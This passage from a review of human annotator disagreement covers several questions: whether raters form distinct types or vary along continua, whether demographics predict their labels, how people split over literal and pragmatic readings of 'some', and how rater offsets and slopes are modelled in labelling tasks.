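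### How often supposed types turn out to be continuous

Psychologists have developed taxometric methods to tell types from continua. One of them ranks people on one measure, cuts the ranking at successive points, and compares how the people above and below each cut score, on average, on a second measure. If there are two types, the difference is largest when the cut falls near the boundary between them. If people vary along a continuum instead, the difference tends to be largest when the cut is near either end of the ranking.

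Researchers used to judge such curves by eye. Most now simulate data with types and data on a continuum, then calculate an index from 0 to 1 that shows which simulation the real curve resembles more. Values below 0.45 favour a continuum and values above 0.55 favour types. The meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues found five times as many continua as types, and the average index was about 0.40. Only 17% of findings that used the index supported types, compared with 58% of those that didn't.

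Response styles were among the most clearly continuous traits. But this category mainly covered ways of presenting oneself, such as feigning or exaggerating symptoms, so the result is only indirect evidence about strict and lenient raters.

Recruitment can make types appear even when the analysis is careful. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. Among analyses that had probably merged separately recruited samples, 65% found types, compared with 15% of the others. The researchers also simulated a purely continuous trait, adding 1,000 people from the top 1% to 1,000 from the general population. Across 1,000 runs, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, compared with a median of 0.47 without the extra recruits.

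The same could happen with a panel that combines experts and crowd workers, or committed supporters of two parties. The gap between the groups would be real within that panel, but it wouldn't show that raters in general come in two types.

### Too few shared items

All of this is harder when raters have few items in common. In Lo and Basile's *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives* (2023), 74 people judged whether replies on social media were ironic. Each person judged about 200 of the 3,000 replies, so two people would share about 13 on average if the researchers had assigned replies at random.

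When raters share so few items, the pairs that look most alike are often those with the fewest items in common. If every pair had a true agreement rate of 70%, about a third of the pairs that share three items would agree on all three, but only one in a hundred of those that share 13 would agree on all 13. A clustering algorithm that ignores how many items each pair shares can group raters who agreed by chance.

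Lo and Basile had to assume an agreement score (alpha) for some pairs of raters. For 82 pairs with no items in common, they set alpha to 0, the level of chance. Another 158 pairs agreed on every item they shared, but alpha was undefined because all their labels were the same. They set it to 1 for these pairs, so two people who had both called a few replies "not ironic" counted as perfectly alike.

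Partial pooling is a safer solution. If the average agreement is 70%, the analyst can give every pair of raters ten extra imaginary items, seven of which match. Three matches out of three then count as 77% agreement, and 13 out of 13 as 87%.

Groups can also arise from which raters labeled the same items. When raters work in batches, those who share an easy batch agree more than those who share a hard one, so the clusters may just be the batches. Shuffling the labels among each item's raters helps to detect this, because the batches stay intact and any clusters they cause should still appear.

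### Do the groups match demographic ones?

Demographic information provides an outside check on groups that a method found from labels alone. If the groups closely match differences in age, gender or nationality, they are unlikely to be accidents of the algorithm. A poor match is much weaker evidence against them, because people who judge alike may have nothing else in common.

So far, clusters of raters match the raters' demographics only weakly. Lo and Basile clustered their raters by pairwise agreement and compared the five clusters with the raters' gender, nationality and generation. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match, was 0.03 for gender and slightly below zero for the other two. The share of replies called ironic ranged from 17% to 45% across the clusters, so the raters' readiness to see irony probably explains part of the grouping.

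A second method gave an index of 0.10 for nationality. But it measured how similar two raters were by their total number of matching labels, which depends heavily on how many items they both rated. If people of the same nationality tended to rate the same replies, that alone could explain the result.

Vitsakis and colleagues trained models to predict individual labels and then clustered the models' internal representations of those labels. In a dataset where 784 people judged whether news sentences were biased, the best model produced 19 clusters. The mix of political leanings differed from the whole dataset's by at least ten percentage points in 37% of the clusters, and the mix of education levels did in 21%. Vitsakis and colleagues see this as evidence of minority perspectives, but the evidence is fairly weak, since clusters that draw on few raters can differ this much by chance and most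 clusters didn't reach the ten-point threshold.

### Do demographics predict individual labels?

Researchers can also start from demographic groups and test whether they help predict labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 people who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a shared component that processed the text and a separate layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to these groups at random.

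The real groups predicted labels no better than the random ones. For men's labels, the model scored 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women's labels, all three scores were between 62.2 and 62.4. Scores are out of 100 and give both labels equal weight. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. But the basic model had already learned from roughly 17 labels per rater, so the experiment shows only that demographics added nothing detectable to what the model learned from those labels.

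In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for people whose labels were not in the training data. They trained a language model on five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. Different versions of the model received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, both or neither.

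Demographics slightly improved the model's predictions of how known raters would label new texts, and the raters' identification numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers made no substantial difference. For new raters, demographics gave practically no advantage over the text alone.

The small gain for known raters seems to have come from recognising individuals. It was largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model could use a unique combination to identify a rater and predict their labels from how they had labelled other texts. The success of the identification numbers confirms that raters have consistent habits, but individual quirks or differences in strictness would explain it just as well as types.

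There is also good evidence that demographic groups differ. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compared the split in ratings within demographic groups with the split within random groups of the same sizes. They found that gender and race consistently explained part of the polarisation in four datasets on toxicity and hate speech. Differences were larger between groups further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters. This pattern looks more like a difference of degree than of type.

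Orlikowski and colleagues also used two of these four datasets, one in each study. The results are compatible because a group difference can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 65% of one group and 55% of another call a comment toxic. With 1,000 labels from each group, the difference would be more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Yet the best guess for any member of either group would be "toxic", so knowing the group wouldn't change any prediction.

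Prediction results also differ between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which adding raters' demographics to the text improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding their identification numbers made predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues leave open how far differences in the data and models explain the different results.

The task probably matters too. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic differences are clearest for socially charged material and inconsistent for tasks such as judging word similarity or whether one sentence follows from another. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss earlier work which found that gay and transgender raters, among others, tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic. Demographics may therefore predict labels better when the items concern the raters' own groups than when they come from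 a broad collection of toxic comments. Attitudes may also be more informative than background. In one study that Xu and Jurgens describe, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

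## Do people who judge what a sentence means form consistent groups?

Raters can also disagree about sentences that have nothing to do with their background or values. When people are asked whether "Some oaks are trees" is true, many answer "true" and many others "false", although they all know that every oak is a tree. Researchers have run this kind of experiment for more than twenty years, usually with the same people judging many sentences of the same form, so it is the best-studied case for testing whether raters form types.

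### Two readings of "some"

The sentence literally means that at least one oak is a tree, which is true. In conversation, however, people usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", because a speaker who knew that all oaks are trees would normally say "all". The sentence is false on this pragmatic reading. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners reach such readings by assuming that speakers give as much information as the conversation needs. Linguists call the added "not all" a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" form a scale from weaker to stronger, as do "or" and "and".

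*Processing scalar implicature* (Tavano and Kaiser, 2010) describes a 2003 experiment in which Noveck and Posada had 19 adults judge sentences such as "Some elephants have trunks". Twelve consistently gave the pragmatic answer ("false") and seven consistently gave the literal one ("true"). The pragmatic responders were slower, taking 1,064 milliseconds on average compared with 647 for the literal responders. The split was less clear in an experiment Noveck published in 2001, where six of 15 adults were pragmatic, five were literal and four switched between the two answers.

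Bott and Noveck (2004) also found literal and pragmatic responders, and some mixed ones. In one of their experiments, described in Khorsheed and Gotzner's (2023) *A closer look at the sources of variability in scalar implicature derivation*, people had either three seconds or 900 milliseconds to answer. Pragmatic answers were rarer with the shorter deadline, when 72% of answers were literal. So whether someone counts as a literal or a pragmatic responder depends partly on how long they have to think.

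### Where to draw the line

Few people give the same answer every time, so researchers had to decide how much consistency to require before assigning someone to a group. *Some but not all speakers sometimes but not always derive scalar implicatures* (Ramotowska, Marty and colleagues, 2024) lists thresholds of 70%, 80%, 83% and 90% in earlier studies. Everyone fell into one of the two groups in the study that used 70%, compared with 21 of 24 people in a study that used 80% and only seven of 18 in one that used 83%. The studies also differed in other ways, but the threshold alone can make a large difference. Someone who tosses a coin for each of ten sentences has a 34% chance of giving the same answer at least seven times, but only a 2% chance of doing so at least nine times.

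Many people can meet a strict threshold for consistency even if they don't form distinct types. Suppose people's tendency to answer "false" varied evenly from never to always. Every possible number of "false" answers to ten sentences would then be equally common, and 36% of people would give the same answer at least nine times. In the three experiments in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures* (Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott, 2026), 42%, 60% and 67% of people met this threshold. The first figure comes from only 52 people and is not clearly above 36%. The other two come from about 100 people each and are well above it, so people do gather at the extremes.

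### Three classes of students

Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, avoided thresholds by using latent class analysis, which infers groups from the pattern of answers. They had 139 psychology students in Leuven judge 20 Dutch sentences like the one about oaks, mixed with 20 control sentences that were plainly true or false. After excluding nine students who did badly on the controls, they compared models with one to five classes. The three-class model fit best, with a BIC of 2,057 (lower is better), compared with 3,627 for one class, 2,109 for two and 2,112 for four. Three classes also fit best in a second experiment, which kept 302 of 322 students.

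| Class | Probability of answering "false" (experiment 1) | Share of students, experiment 1 | Share of students, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.05 | 34% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | 0.64 | 21% | 12% |
| Pragmatic | 0.94 | 45% | 71% |

Knowing a student's class helps predict their individual answers. According to the figures for the first experiment, always predicting the majority answer, "false", would be right about 57% of the time, while predicting from the student's class would be right about 88% of the time. It also takes few answers to place a student in a class. A student who answers "true" to three sentences has a 97% probability of belonging to the literal class, and one who answers "false" to three has an 87% probability of belonging to the pragmatic class.

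Whether the classes differ in kind is less clear. Within each class, the probability of answering "false" was much the same for every sentence, so the classes differ only in whether that probability is low, middling or high. This is the warning sign that Toffalini and colleagues describe. However, Heyman and Schaeken describe the data as U-shaped, since many students gave nearly all literal or nearly all pragmatic answers.

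But a continuum can also produce a U shape if every item divides people at the same point, as happened with the nine raters. That could be the case here, because the 20 sentences were very similar. People who object slightly more than average to a needlessly weak statement might reject all 20, people who object slightly less might accept all 20, and those near the boundary would form the inconsistent class. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need sentences that vary in how odd they sound.

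The pragmatic class also grew from 45% of students in the first experiment to 71% in the second, a difference of about five standard errors, although the sentences and the university were the same. The students in the second experiment may have been looking for a catch because they had just answered three trick questions and two personality questionnaires. In Leuven most answers were "false", but 71% of answers to such sentences were "true" among the British participants of Ramotowska and colleagues, who had to answer quickly. A majority vote would therefore give opposite labels to much the same sentence in the two studies.

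Heyman and Schaeken also looked for characteristics that predict a student's class. Working memory, the five main personality traits, autistic traits and the ability to resist an intuitive wrong answer did not improve the model. Neither did a hard-to-read font. The only predictor was how quickly students answered the critical sentences, with faster students more likely to belong to the literal class. Speed on the control sentences made no difference.

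This result is weaker than it sounds. Adding response time lowered the BIC from 2,057 to 2,040 in the first experiment but barely changed it in the second, from 4,401 to 4,400. Response time also comes from the same answers that determine the students' class, so it isn't independent information about them. Heyman and Schaeken suggest that the pragmatic reading itself may take longer, in which case speed would be a result of the reading and wouldn't explain why someone prefers it. Khorsheed and Gotzner describe other studies with mixed results. Some link pragmatic answers to better working memory or to skill at inferring what other people think, while others find no link with working memory.

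### The same people on another day

The groups may also arise because participants feel they should answer similar sentences the same way within one experiment, as Tavano and Kaiser suggest. Someone who hesitates over the first sentence and happens to choose "false" might then stick with it for the other 19. If so, many people could end up in a different group on another day.

Ryzhova, Loy and Demberg (2022), in *Pragmatic comprehension of implicatures*, tested this by giving the same people seven kinds of implicature task on two occasions. People were strongly consistent over time and between very similar tasks, but their results did not correlate between different classes of implicature. The consistency over time counts against Tavano and Kaiser's explanation, unless people remembered their earlier choices and stuck to them.

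*Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans* (Ryzhova, 2026) describes a study of this design in more detail. In the final sample, 156 people completed two sessions about a week apart, answering on sliders from 0 to 100. Besides "some" and "or", the tasks covered numerals, where "two" can mean "at least two" or "exactly two", and inferences from needless information, which Ryzhova calls atypicality inferences. For example, people who read that someone went to a restaurant and ate there may infer that this person doesn't usually eat in restaurants, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention the eating.

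| Tasks compared | Correlation between people's average answers |
|---|---|
| "Or" in simple sentences and in more complex ones | 0.86 |
| Two versions of "some" in complex sentences | 0.69 |
| Simple "some" and simple "or" | 0.55 |
| Simple "some" and one version of complex "some" | 0.36 |
| Numerals and any other task | Not significant |
| Atypicality inferences and any other task | Not significant |

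A correlation of 0.55 means that people's answers about "some" account for only about 30% of the variance in their answers about "or". The correlation between simple and complex sentences with "some" was even lower, so people's preference depends on the construction even for a single word. With 156 people and a correction for multiple comparisons, correlations below about 0.2 would probably not have been significant, so numerals and atypicality inferences may still be weakly related to the other tasks. Each person's atypicality score was also an average of only four differences, so noise could hide a real relationship.

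Two tasks can correlate even when one produces far fewer pragmatic answers. *Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task* cites a survey of ten experiments in which the average rate of implicatures was 56.5% for "some" and 35% for "or". If a single group of people had these rates, at least a fifth of the group's readings would be pragmatic for "some" but literal for "or".

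### When the sentence changes

Ramotowska and colleagues tested whether people keep the same preference when the sentence contains a negation. They gave 95 native English speakers three types of sentence, with five of each type: "Some eagles are birds", "Some eagles are not insects" and "Not all eagles are insects". All three are literally true. But the negated sentences suggest that some eagles *are* insects, so people who draw this implicature answer "false".

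Five answers are too few to estimate a person's rate well on their own, so the researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which also uses information about the group to which the person probably belongs. If $Y_{ij}$ is the number of "true" answers that person *i* gives to sentence type *j*, the model is

$$Y_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(5,\,p_{ij}), \qquad p_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}(a_{ij},\,5-a_{ij})$$

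where $p_{ij}$ is the person's underlying rate of answering "true". The average rate in the person's group is $a_{ij}/5$, which is above one half for literal responders and below one half for pragmatic ones. The model estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group.

The researchers then compared models that differed in how much a person's group could vary by sentence type. They used WAIC, which is lower for models that should predict new data better. WAIC was 956 when each person had a single preference for all three types, 948 when each person could have a different preference for each type, and 898 when each person could have one preference for "some" and another for the two negated types. On average, the probability of being a literal responder was 0.86 for "some" but only 0.34 for the negated sentences, so at least half of the people must have been literal responders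 for "some" and pragmatic responders for the negated sentences.

This is good evidence that people's preferences change with the sentence, but it isn't good evidence that people come in two types. The group boundary at one half is also a threshold, even though the model allows for uncertainty about who falls on which side. None of the models let people vary along a continuum without dividing them at one half.

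In *Individual differences in the delay effect across scales* (2025), Ramotowska applied the same model to four earlier datasets covering many more words. The version with a separate preference for each word fit best. In one experiment, literal answers ranged from 38% for "some" to 71% for "low", where calling a battery low implicates that it is not empty. Each person judged each word only three times, so the estimates of individual preferences are uncertain, but the result agrees with the modest correlations in Ryzhova's study.

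Raters may hardly disagree about many words, which would leave little for types to explain. *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity* reports earlier findings that the share of people who drew the implicature ranged from 4% to 100%, depending on the expression. At either end of this range, nearly everyone gives the same answer. According to *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?*, rates also vary widely between words for "or", both within and across languages, so translating a labelling task could change how many raters appear to be pragmatic.

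Context also affects how people interpret a sentence. *Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature* (Yang, Minai and Fiorentino, 2018) describes an experiment in which a story character said "I cut some steaks" in reply to either "Did you cut all the steaks?" or "Did you cut any steaks?" The question affected how participants interpreted "some", since "not all" is relevant only to the question about all the steaks. Participants also differed in how sensitive they were to the question. This sensitivity is a different trait from a general preference for one reading, and judging sentences in isolation can't reveal it.

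Beliefs about the speaker have a similar effect. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, found that people may read the same ambiguous utterance literally or as an implicature, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is, and that they adapt quickly as they learn more about a particular speaker. "Some oaks are trees" comes with neither a question nor a speaker, so raters have to imagine why anyone would say it. Literal and pragmatic responders may therefore differ partly because they imagine different situations.

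### What people mean by "false"

All of this assumes that people who answer "false" have understood "some" as "some but not all". Kissine and De Brabanter (2023), in *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*, dispute this. Suppose a picture shows that a basketball player scored with every shot, and the sentence is "The player scored some of his shots". A participant may know from experience that cooperative speakers don't use "some" in this situation, and can reject the sentence as inappropriate without thinking "not all". The task only lets them reject it by answering "false".

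Kissine and De Brabanter note that results in earlier studies differed with the question participants were asked. When asked whether such sentences were true, participants answered "false" about 30% to 40% of the time. When asked whether the sentences were appropriate, they answered negatively 80% to 98% of the time. In Kissine and De Brabanter's own experiments, people judged a sentence against a picture and then chose a paraphrase. Even after answering "false", they mostly chose "some, maybe all" over "some, but not all".

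Bull-Morales and colleagues reanalysed these data and came to a different conclusion. In one experiment, people chose "some, but not all" after 35% of "false" answers but only 4% of "true" answers, so the label and the reading were clearly related. The researchers also suspect that the pictures distorted the choice of paraphrase. The player in the picture had scored every time, which fits "some, maybe all" but contradicts "some, but not all".

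They therefore ran three experiments without pictures, using sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". Participants first answered "true" or "false" and then chose the literal paraphrase, the pragmatic one ("some but not all") or neither. They chose the pragmatic paraphrase after 74%, 68% and 61% of "false" answers in the three experiments, but also after 30%, 28% and 18% of "true" answers. Since "true" was the more common answer, these percentages imply that more than a third of the pragmatic paraphrases each time followed a "true" answer. Some people may have changed their interpretation when they saw the paraphrases, as Bull-Morales and colleagues suggest. The results still make it likely that most "false" answers involve the implicature, but a "true" answer is poor evidence that a person hasn't drawn it.

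Tavano and Kaiser reached a similar conclusion from eye movements. Their participants seemed to be aware of the implicature whichever answer they gave, and some who answered literally showed signs of extra processing. Many supposedly literal responders may therefore notice that "some" is too weak but not think this makes the sentence false.

Rater types are defined by how people answer, whatever the reason, so these groups still count as types. But the reason affects how widely the types are likely to hold across tasks. If literal and pragmatic responders understand "some" differently, they should also disagree when the task offers other labels or asks what follows from the sentence. If they differ only in what they are willing to call false, adding a label such as "true but misleading" could lead many of them to choose the same answer.

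These experiments therefore demonstrate only narrow types. Someone who rejects "Some oaks are trees" today will probably reject "Some ants are insects" next week, but may well accept a sentence with "or", and we can't predict how they will read "two". A labelling project could sort most raters with about three test sentences containing "some". It would need separate tests for other constructions, though, and most texts contain many.

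## Do raters differ in how they read a text or in how they use the labels?

People who reject "Some oaks are trees" may understand "some" as "some but not all", or they may just be reluctant to call a misleading sentence true. The same doubt arises in other labelling tasks. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes raters who judge a text differently from raters who judge it the same way but choose different labels. In the study, crowd workers rated how much information was missing from machine-written answers to questions about an article. Five workers disagreed about whether the information missing from one answer was minor or major, although some of their explanations named the same omission.

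This distinction matters because an analyst can correct for a rater who is merely strict by adding a constant to their scores, but no constant will turn the scores of a rater who reads texts differently into the scores another rater would have given.

### Offsets and weights

The simplest model of a rater's habits gives each rater an offset, which statisticians call a random intercept:

$$y_{ij} = m_j + a_i + e_{ij}, \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_a^2)$$

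In this shorter form of the earlier equation for noise, $m_j$ is the item's average, $a_i$ is the rater's offset, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The intercept is "random" because the model treats the raters as a sample from a population whose offsets vary with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The model therefore pulls the offsets of raters who gave few labels towards the average, which is called partial pooling.

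Random slopes also let raters respond differently to features of the items:

$$y_{ij} = a_i + \sum_k b_{ik}x_{jk} + e_{ij}, \qquad b_{ik} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

$x_{jk}$ is how strongly item *j* has feature *k*, $b_{ik}$ is the weight rater *i* gives this feature, and $\beta_k$ is the average weight across raters.

Suppose three raters score how well conclusions follow from a text. Each conclusion has two values from 0 to 10, one for how clearly the text states it and one for how likely it is based on general knowledge. Rater 1's score is 6 times the first value plus 2 times the second. Rater 2 calculates the same score and adds 20. Rater 3's score is 2 times the first value plus 6 times the second.

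| | Stated in the text | Likely on general knowledge | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion 1 | 8 | 2 | 52 | 72 | 28 |
| Conclusion 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Conclusion 3 | 2 | 8 | 28 | 48 | 52 |

Subtracting 20 from rater 2's scores makes them identical to rater 1's. Rater 3 has the same average as rater 1 but ranks the conclusions in the opposite order, so shifting the scores by a constant can't make them match. Averaging the scores of raters 1 and 3 gives 40 for every conclusion, although each rater sees clear differences between the conclusions.

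Raters' slopes can differ even when they read a text the same way. A rater with half of rater 1's weights would score the conclusions 26, 20 and 14, ranking them in the same order but using a narrower part of the scale. Only a difference in the relative weights suggests that a rater looks for something else in the text.

The three raters in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) seemed to weigh features of a text differently. They judged whether articles were "slop", a term for low-quality machine-written text, and also marked specific faults. One rater's overall verdicts were related to wordiness, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. Only wordiness significantly predicted the second rater's verdicts, and none of the faults significantly predicted the third's. This is weak evidence that the raters used different weights, because a fault can be a significant predictor for one rater and not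 for another even if both weigh it equally.

Many analyses include only offsets. *Who and What?* (2026) studies labels for hateful and offensive text using models that have no random slopes and so can't show whether raters react differently to the same feature of a text.

Raters can also have similar baselines and still read a text differently. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), differences between raters' baselines account for about 1% of the variance in scores, compared with 34% for differences between questions. But the six raters in table A have identical baselines, and half of them still contradict the other half on every claim.

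### Offsets and readings in textual inference

Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, tested whether offsets are enough. They had noticed that raters in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study used the slider very differently even when judging the same 20 sentence pairs. They called such differences shallow if raters make the same judgement but map it to the scale differently, and deep if raters interpret the sentences differently.

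The study used two datasets with ten raters per sentence pair. In one, 507 people chose among three labels for each of 3,938 pairs, judging, for example, whether "Someone knew that something happened" implies that the thing happened. In the other, 1,108 people used a slider to rate 7,936 pairs, judging, for example, whether someone who "didn't think that something happened" thought that it didn't happen.

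All their models used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to turn each pair into a list of numbers $z_j$. A small network $h$, called a head, then converted these numbers into a score for each label. In the model with random intercepts, every rater has an offset for each label:

$$P(y_{ij}) = \text{softmax}(h(z_j) + a_i)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the model with random slopes, each rater has a separate head $h_i$, so the weights on RoBERTa's outputs can differ between raters. For the slider, each rater's offsets include a shift along the scale and a term for how strongly the rater favours the two ends.

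The researchers split the data in four ways: at random, by the main predicate (such as "know" or "think"), by sentence structure, and by rater. They trained models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. In the table below, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and the best possible model that ignores who is answering scores 1. A score above 1 means that information about the rater helped.

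| New in the test data | Labels: no rater effects | Labels: intercepts | Labels: slopes | Slider: no rater effects | Slider: intercepts | Slider: slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.35 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| Predicates | 0.92 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| Structures | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Raters | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

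As long as the training data included the raters, models with rater intercepts reliably beat the model without rater effects. Adding slopes did not help, since their one lead, 1.17 against 1.15, was not statistically significant. Gantt and colleagues conclude that the differences between raters are probably shallow.

For unseen raters, the models had to use the population average instead of personal estimates. The intercept model then had no reliable advantage over the model without rater effects when raters used labels, and it did worse when they used the slider. The slopes model did badly with both labels and the slider. Gantt and colleagues describe a steep drop for both models, but the intercept model still scored 0.98 with labels, which is about the best a model that ignores raters can do.

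Raters differed substantially in which labels they preferred. After the researchers removed the influence of the text, the middle half of the raters had between a 23% and a 42% chance of answering "neutral". Raters who favoured "neutral" tended to use both "contradiction" and "entailment" less, so these preferences were not simply shifts along a scale from one to the other.

The evidence against deeper differences is less convincing. Gantt and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's numbers may not capture the features that raters interpret differently, at least not in a form the heads can use. For example, if no number reflects whether a conclusion depends on general knowledge, a rater's personal head can't adjust how much that dependence affects the predicted label.

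The slopes model may also have had too little data. Going by the published dimensions, each personal head has nearly 100,000 weights, while the average rater supplied only about 60 labels for training. Partial pooling helps, but the slopes model still scored 0.82 on new sentence structures, compared with 1.05 for the intercept model. The slopes model could have matched the intercept model by changing only the offsets, so its lower score suggests it learned differences that weren't real. The sentences also deliberately used "someone" and "something" in place of people and events, so raters had little chance to draw on different knowledge.

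Chew and colleagues also found that raters differed both in strictness and in how they read the text, but more in strictness. Four raters judged one another's labels and explanations. Differences in how readily they accepted them had a standard deviation of 1.08 on the log-odds scale, while the extra tendency of particular pairs to accept or reject each other's work had a standard deviation of 0.48. The variance in strictness was therefore about five times as large. The researchers caution that two raters may agree especially often because they use the same shortcut, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other.

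### What raters' explanations add

Raters' explanations can reveal differences that their labels hide. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a trained annotator sorted the explanations in two inference datasets into eight kinds of reasoning. One text described an author who began with hunches about how agency management can go wrong, and raters judged whether it followed that the hunches were unrealistic. Two raters gave the same reason, that the text doesn't say so, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Two others chose "contradiction" because they thought the hunches were probably realistic. A majority vote would count the three "contradiction" raters as agreeing, although one of them had the same reason as the rater who chose "neutral".

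Three of these four raters chose "entailment" for about 40% of their items, but one of them relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, compared with 20% and 16% for the other two. A model based only on how often each rater chooses "entailment" would treat them as alike.

Hong and colleagues also report that raters who reason in the same way usually choose the same label, but that raters often reach the same label by different reasoning. This is only limited evidence that differences in reading are more common than differences in label use, because some kinds of reasoning are closely tied to one label. For instance, raters who say that the text doesn't mention something usually choose "neutral", so they tend to agree on the label.

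Explanations can identify the rater who wrote them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, a classifier predicted which of four raters had produced a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Identification remained almost perfect after the researchers removed what they could predict from surface features such as length and word choice. They still don't regard the result as a pure measure of reasoning, because writing habits may remain in the data.

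If raters differed only in how they used the labels, converting their explanations to a common scale should make them agree more. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100 according to fixed rules. The scores moved closer to those that experts assigned with the same rules, but agreement between the raters hardly changed, perhaps because they really did judge the answers differently. However, GPT-4 also saw the original labels, and the rules deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for major ones, so the scores probably preserved much of the original disagreement.

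### Habits with particular labels

Some habits are neither a single offset nor clearly a different reading. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli examined a dataset in which 82 people could mark several of 27 emotions in each text. They first measured how broadly each person applied the labels:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{J_i}\sum_j \left(n_{ij}-\bar n_{-i,j}\right)$$

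where $n_{ij}$ is the number of labels that rater *i* gave to item *j*, $\bar n_{-i,j}$ is the average number from the item's other raters, and $J_i$ is the number of items compared. Comparing raters on the same items ensures that nobody looks generous just because they received more emotional texts.

Among the 76 people with at least 100 comparisons, half were within about 0.12 labels of their co-raters' average. The full range was from 0.24 labels below that average to 1.94 above it, but only one person was more than 0.71 above.

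The researchers then looked at six pairs of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, or sadness and grief. Someone who marks many labels will often mark both members of a pair, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that each person's breadth would predict. People still differed, and the same person might combine one pair unusually often but keep another unusually separate. Correcting for these habits would take a separate adjustment for each pair. Chance alone would leave some differences, though, so it would be useful to split the data in half and check whether each person's habits appear in both halves.

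Three research assistants marked up to three of eight emotions in each of 1,677 passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One never combined anger with joy, while another did so 31% more often than that rater's separate use of the two labels would predict. When the first rater chose fear, the second was 52% more likely than usual to choose anticipation, but each rater combined the two emotions less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings of a passage.

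Öhman and colleagues note that such choices reflect both how someone reads the passage and how they understand the task, and that the finished labels don't separate the two. They also warn against treating these habits as stable personality traits. The habits recur across items in one dataset, but the labelling procedure could be causing them. For example, choosing one emotion may bring a related one to mind, and only relabelling in a different order would show how much this matters.

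The third assistant appeared to disagree strongly with the other two, mostly because of missing labels. This person marked an emotion in only 184 of the 1,677 passages and left most others blank, although there was an explicit option for "no emotion". If blanks are counted as "no emotion", the third assistant's agreement with each of the other two is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 passages alone, the scores are 0.39 and 0.38. The other two assistants also agreed better with each other on these passages than elsewhere (0.49 instead of 0.38), so the third had evidently labelled an easier selection, and the higher scores can't be used as estimates for the whole book.

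Raters may also choose a particular label when they are unsure. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied how 164 crowd workers connected neighbouring passages by choosing a linking word, such as "because". Two workers favoured particular relations, and a model that included information about each worker predicted their choices well. Two others often chose "no relation", tending to do so when a passage was hard to interpret, but the model failed to predict when they would choose it. An offset for these two workers would wrongly make "no relation" more likely on easy passages as well.

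Yung and colleagues also examined 300 labels from three workers. They found that 35% matched another worker's label, and attributed 31% to ambiguity in the passages, 15% to the mental demands of the task, 11% to errors and 8% to the task's design. The design problem was that a linking word sometimes expressed the right relation but sounded unnatural in the sentence, so workers could understand a passage the same way and still choose different words.

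### Does the reason lie in the item or the rater?

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) distinguish ten reasons for disagreement about textual inference. They studied items from *ChaosNLI*, each with 100 labels, and assigned reasons 508 times in total, allowing more than one per item.

| Source | Reasons | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
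| Item: uncertain meaning | Vague or ambiguous words; implicatures; presuppositions; conclusions that are likely but not certain; typos and fragments | 347 |
| Task: incomplete guidelines | Whether two sentences refer to the same person or event; which time they refer to; how to judge questions | 102 |
| Rater: behaviour | Overlooking small additions; treating shared words as a sign of entailment | 59 |

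About two thirds of the assignments concern the item, and only 12% concern the rater. But vague or ambiguous words don't always divide raters. In 18% of the items that contained them, at least 80 of the 100 raters chose the same label.

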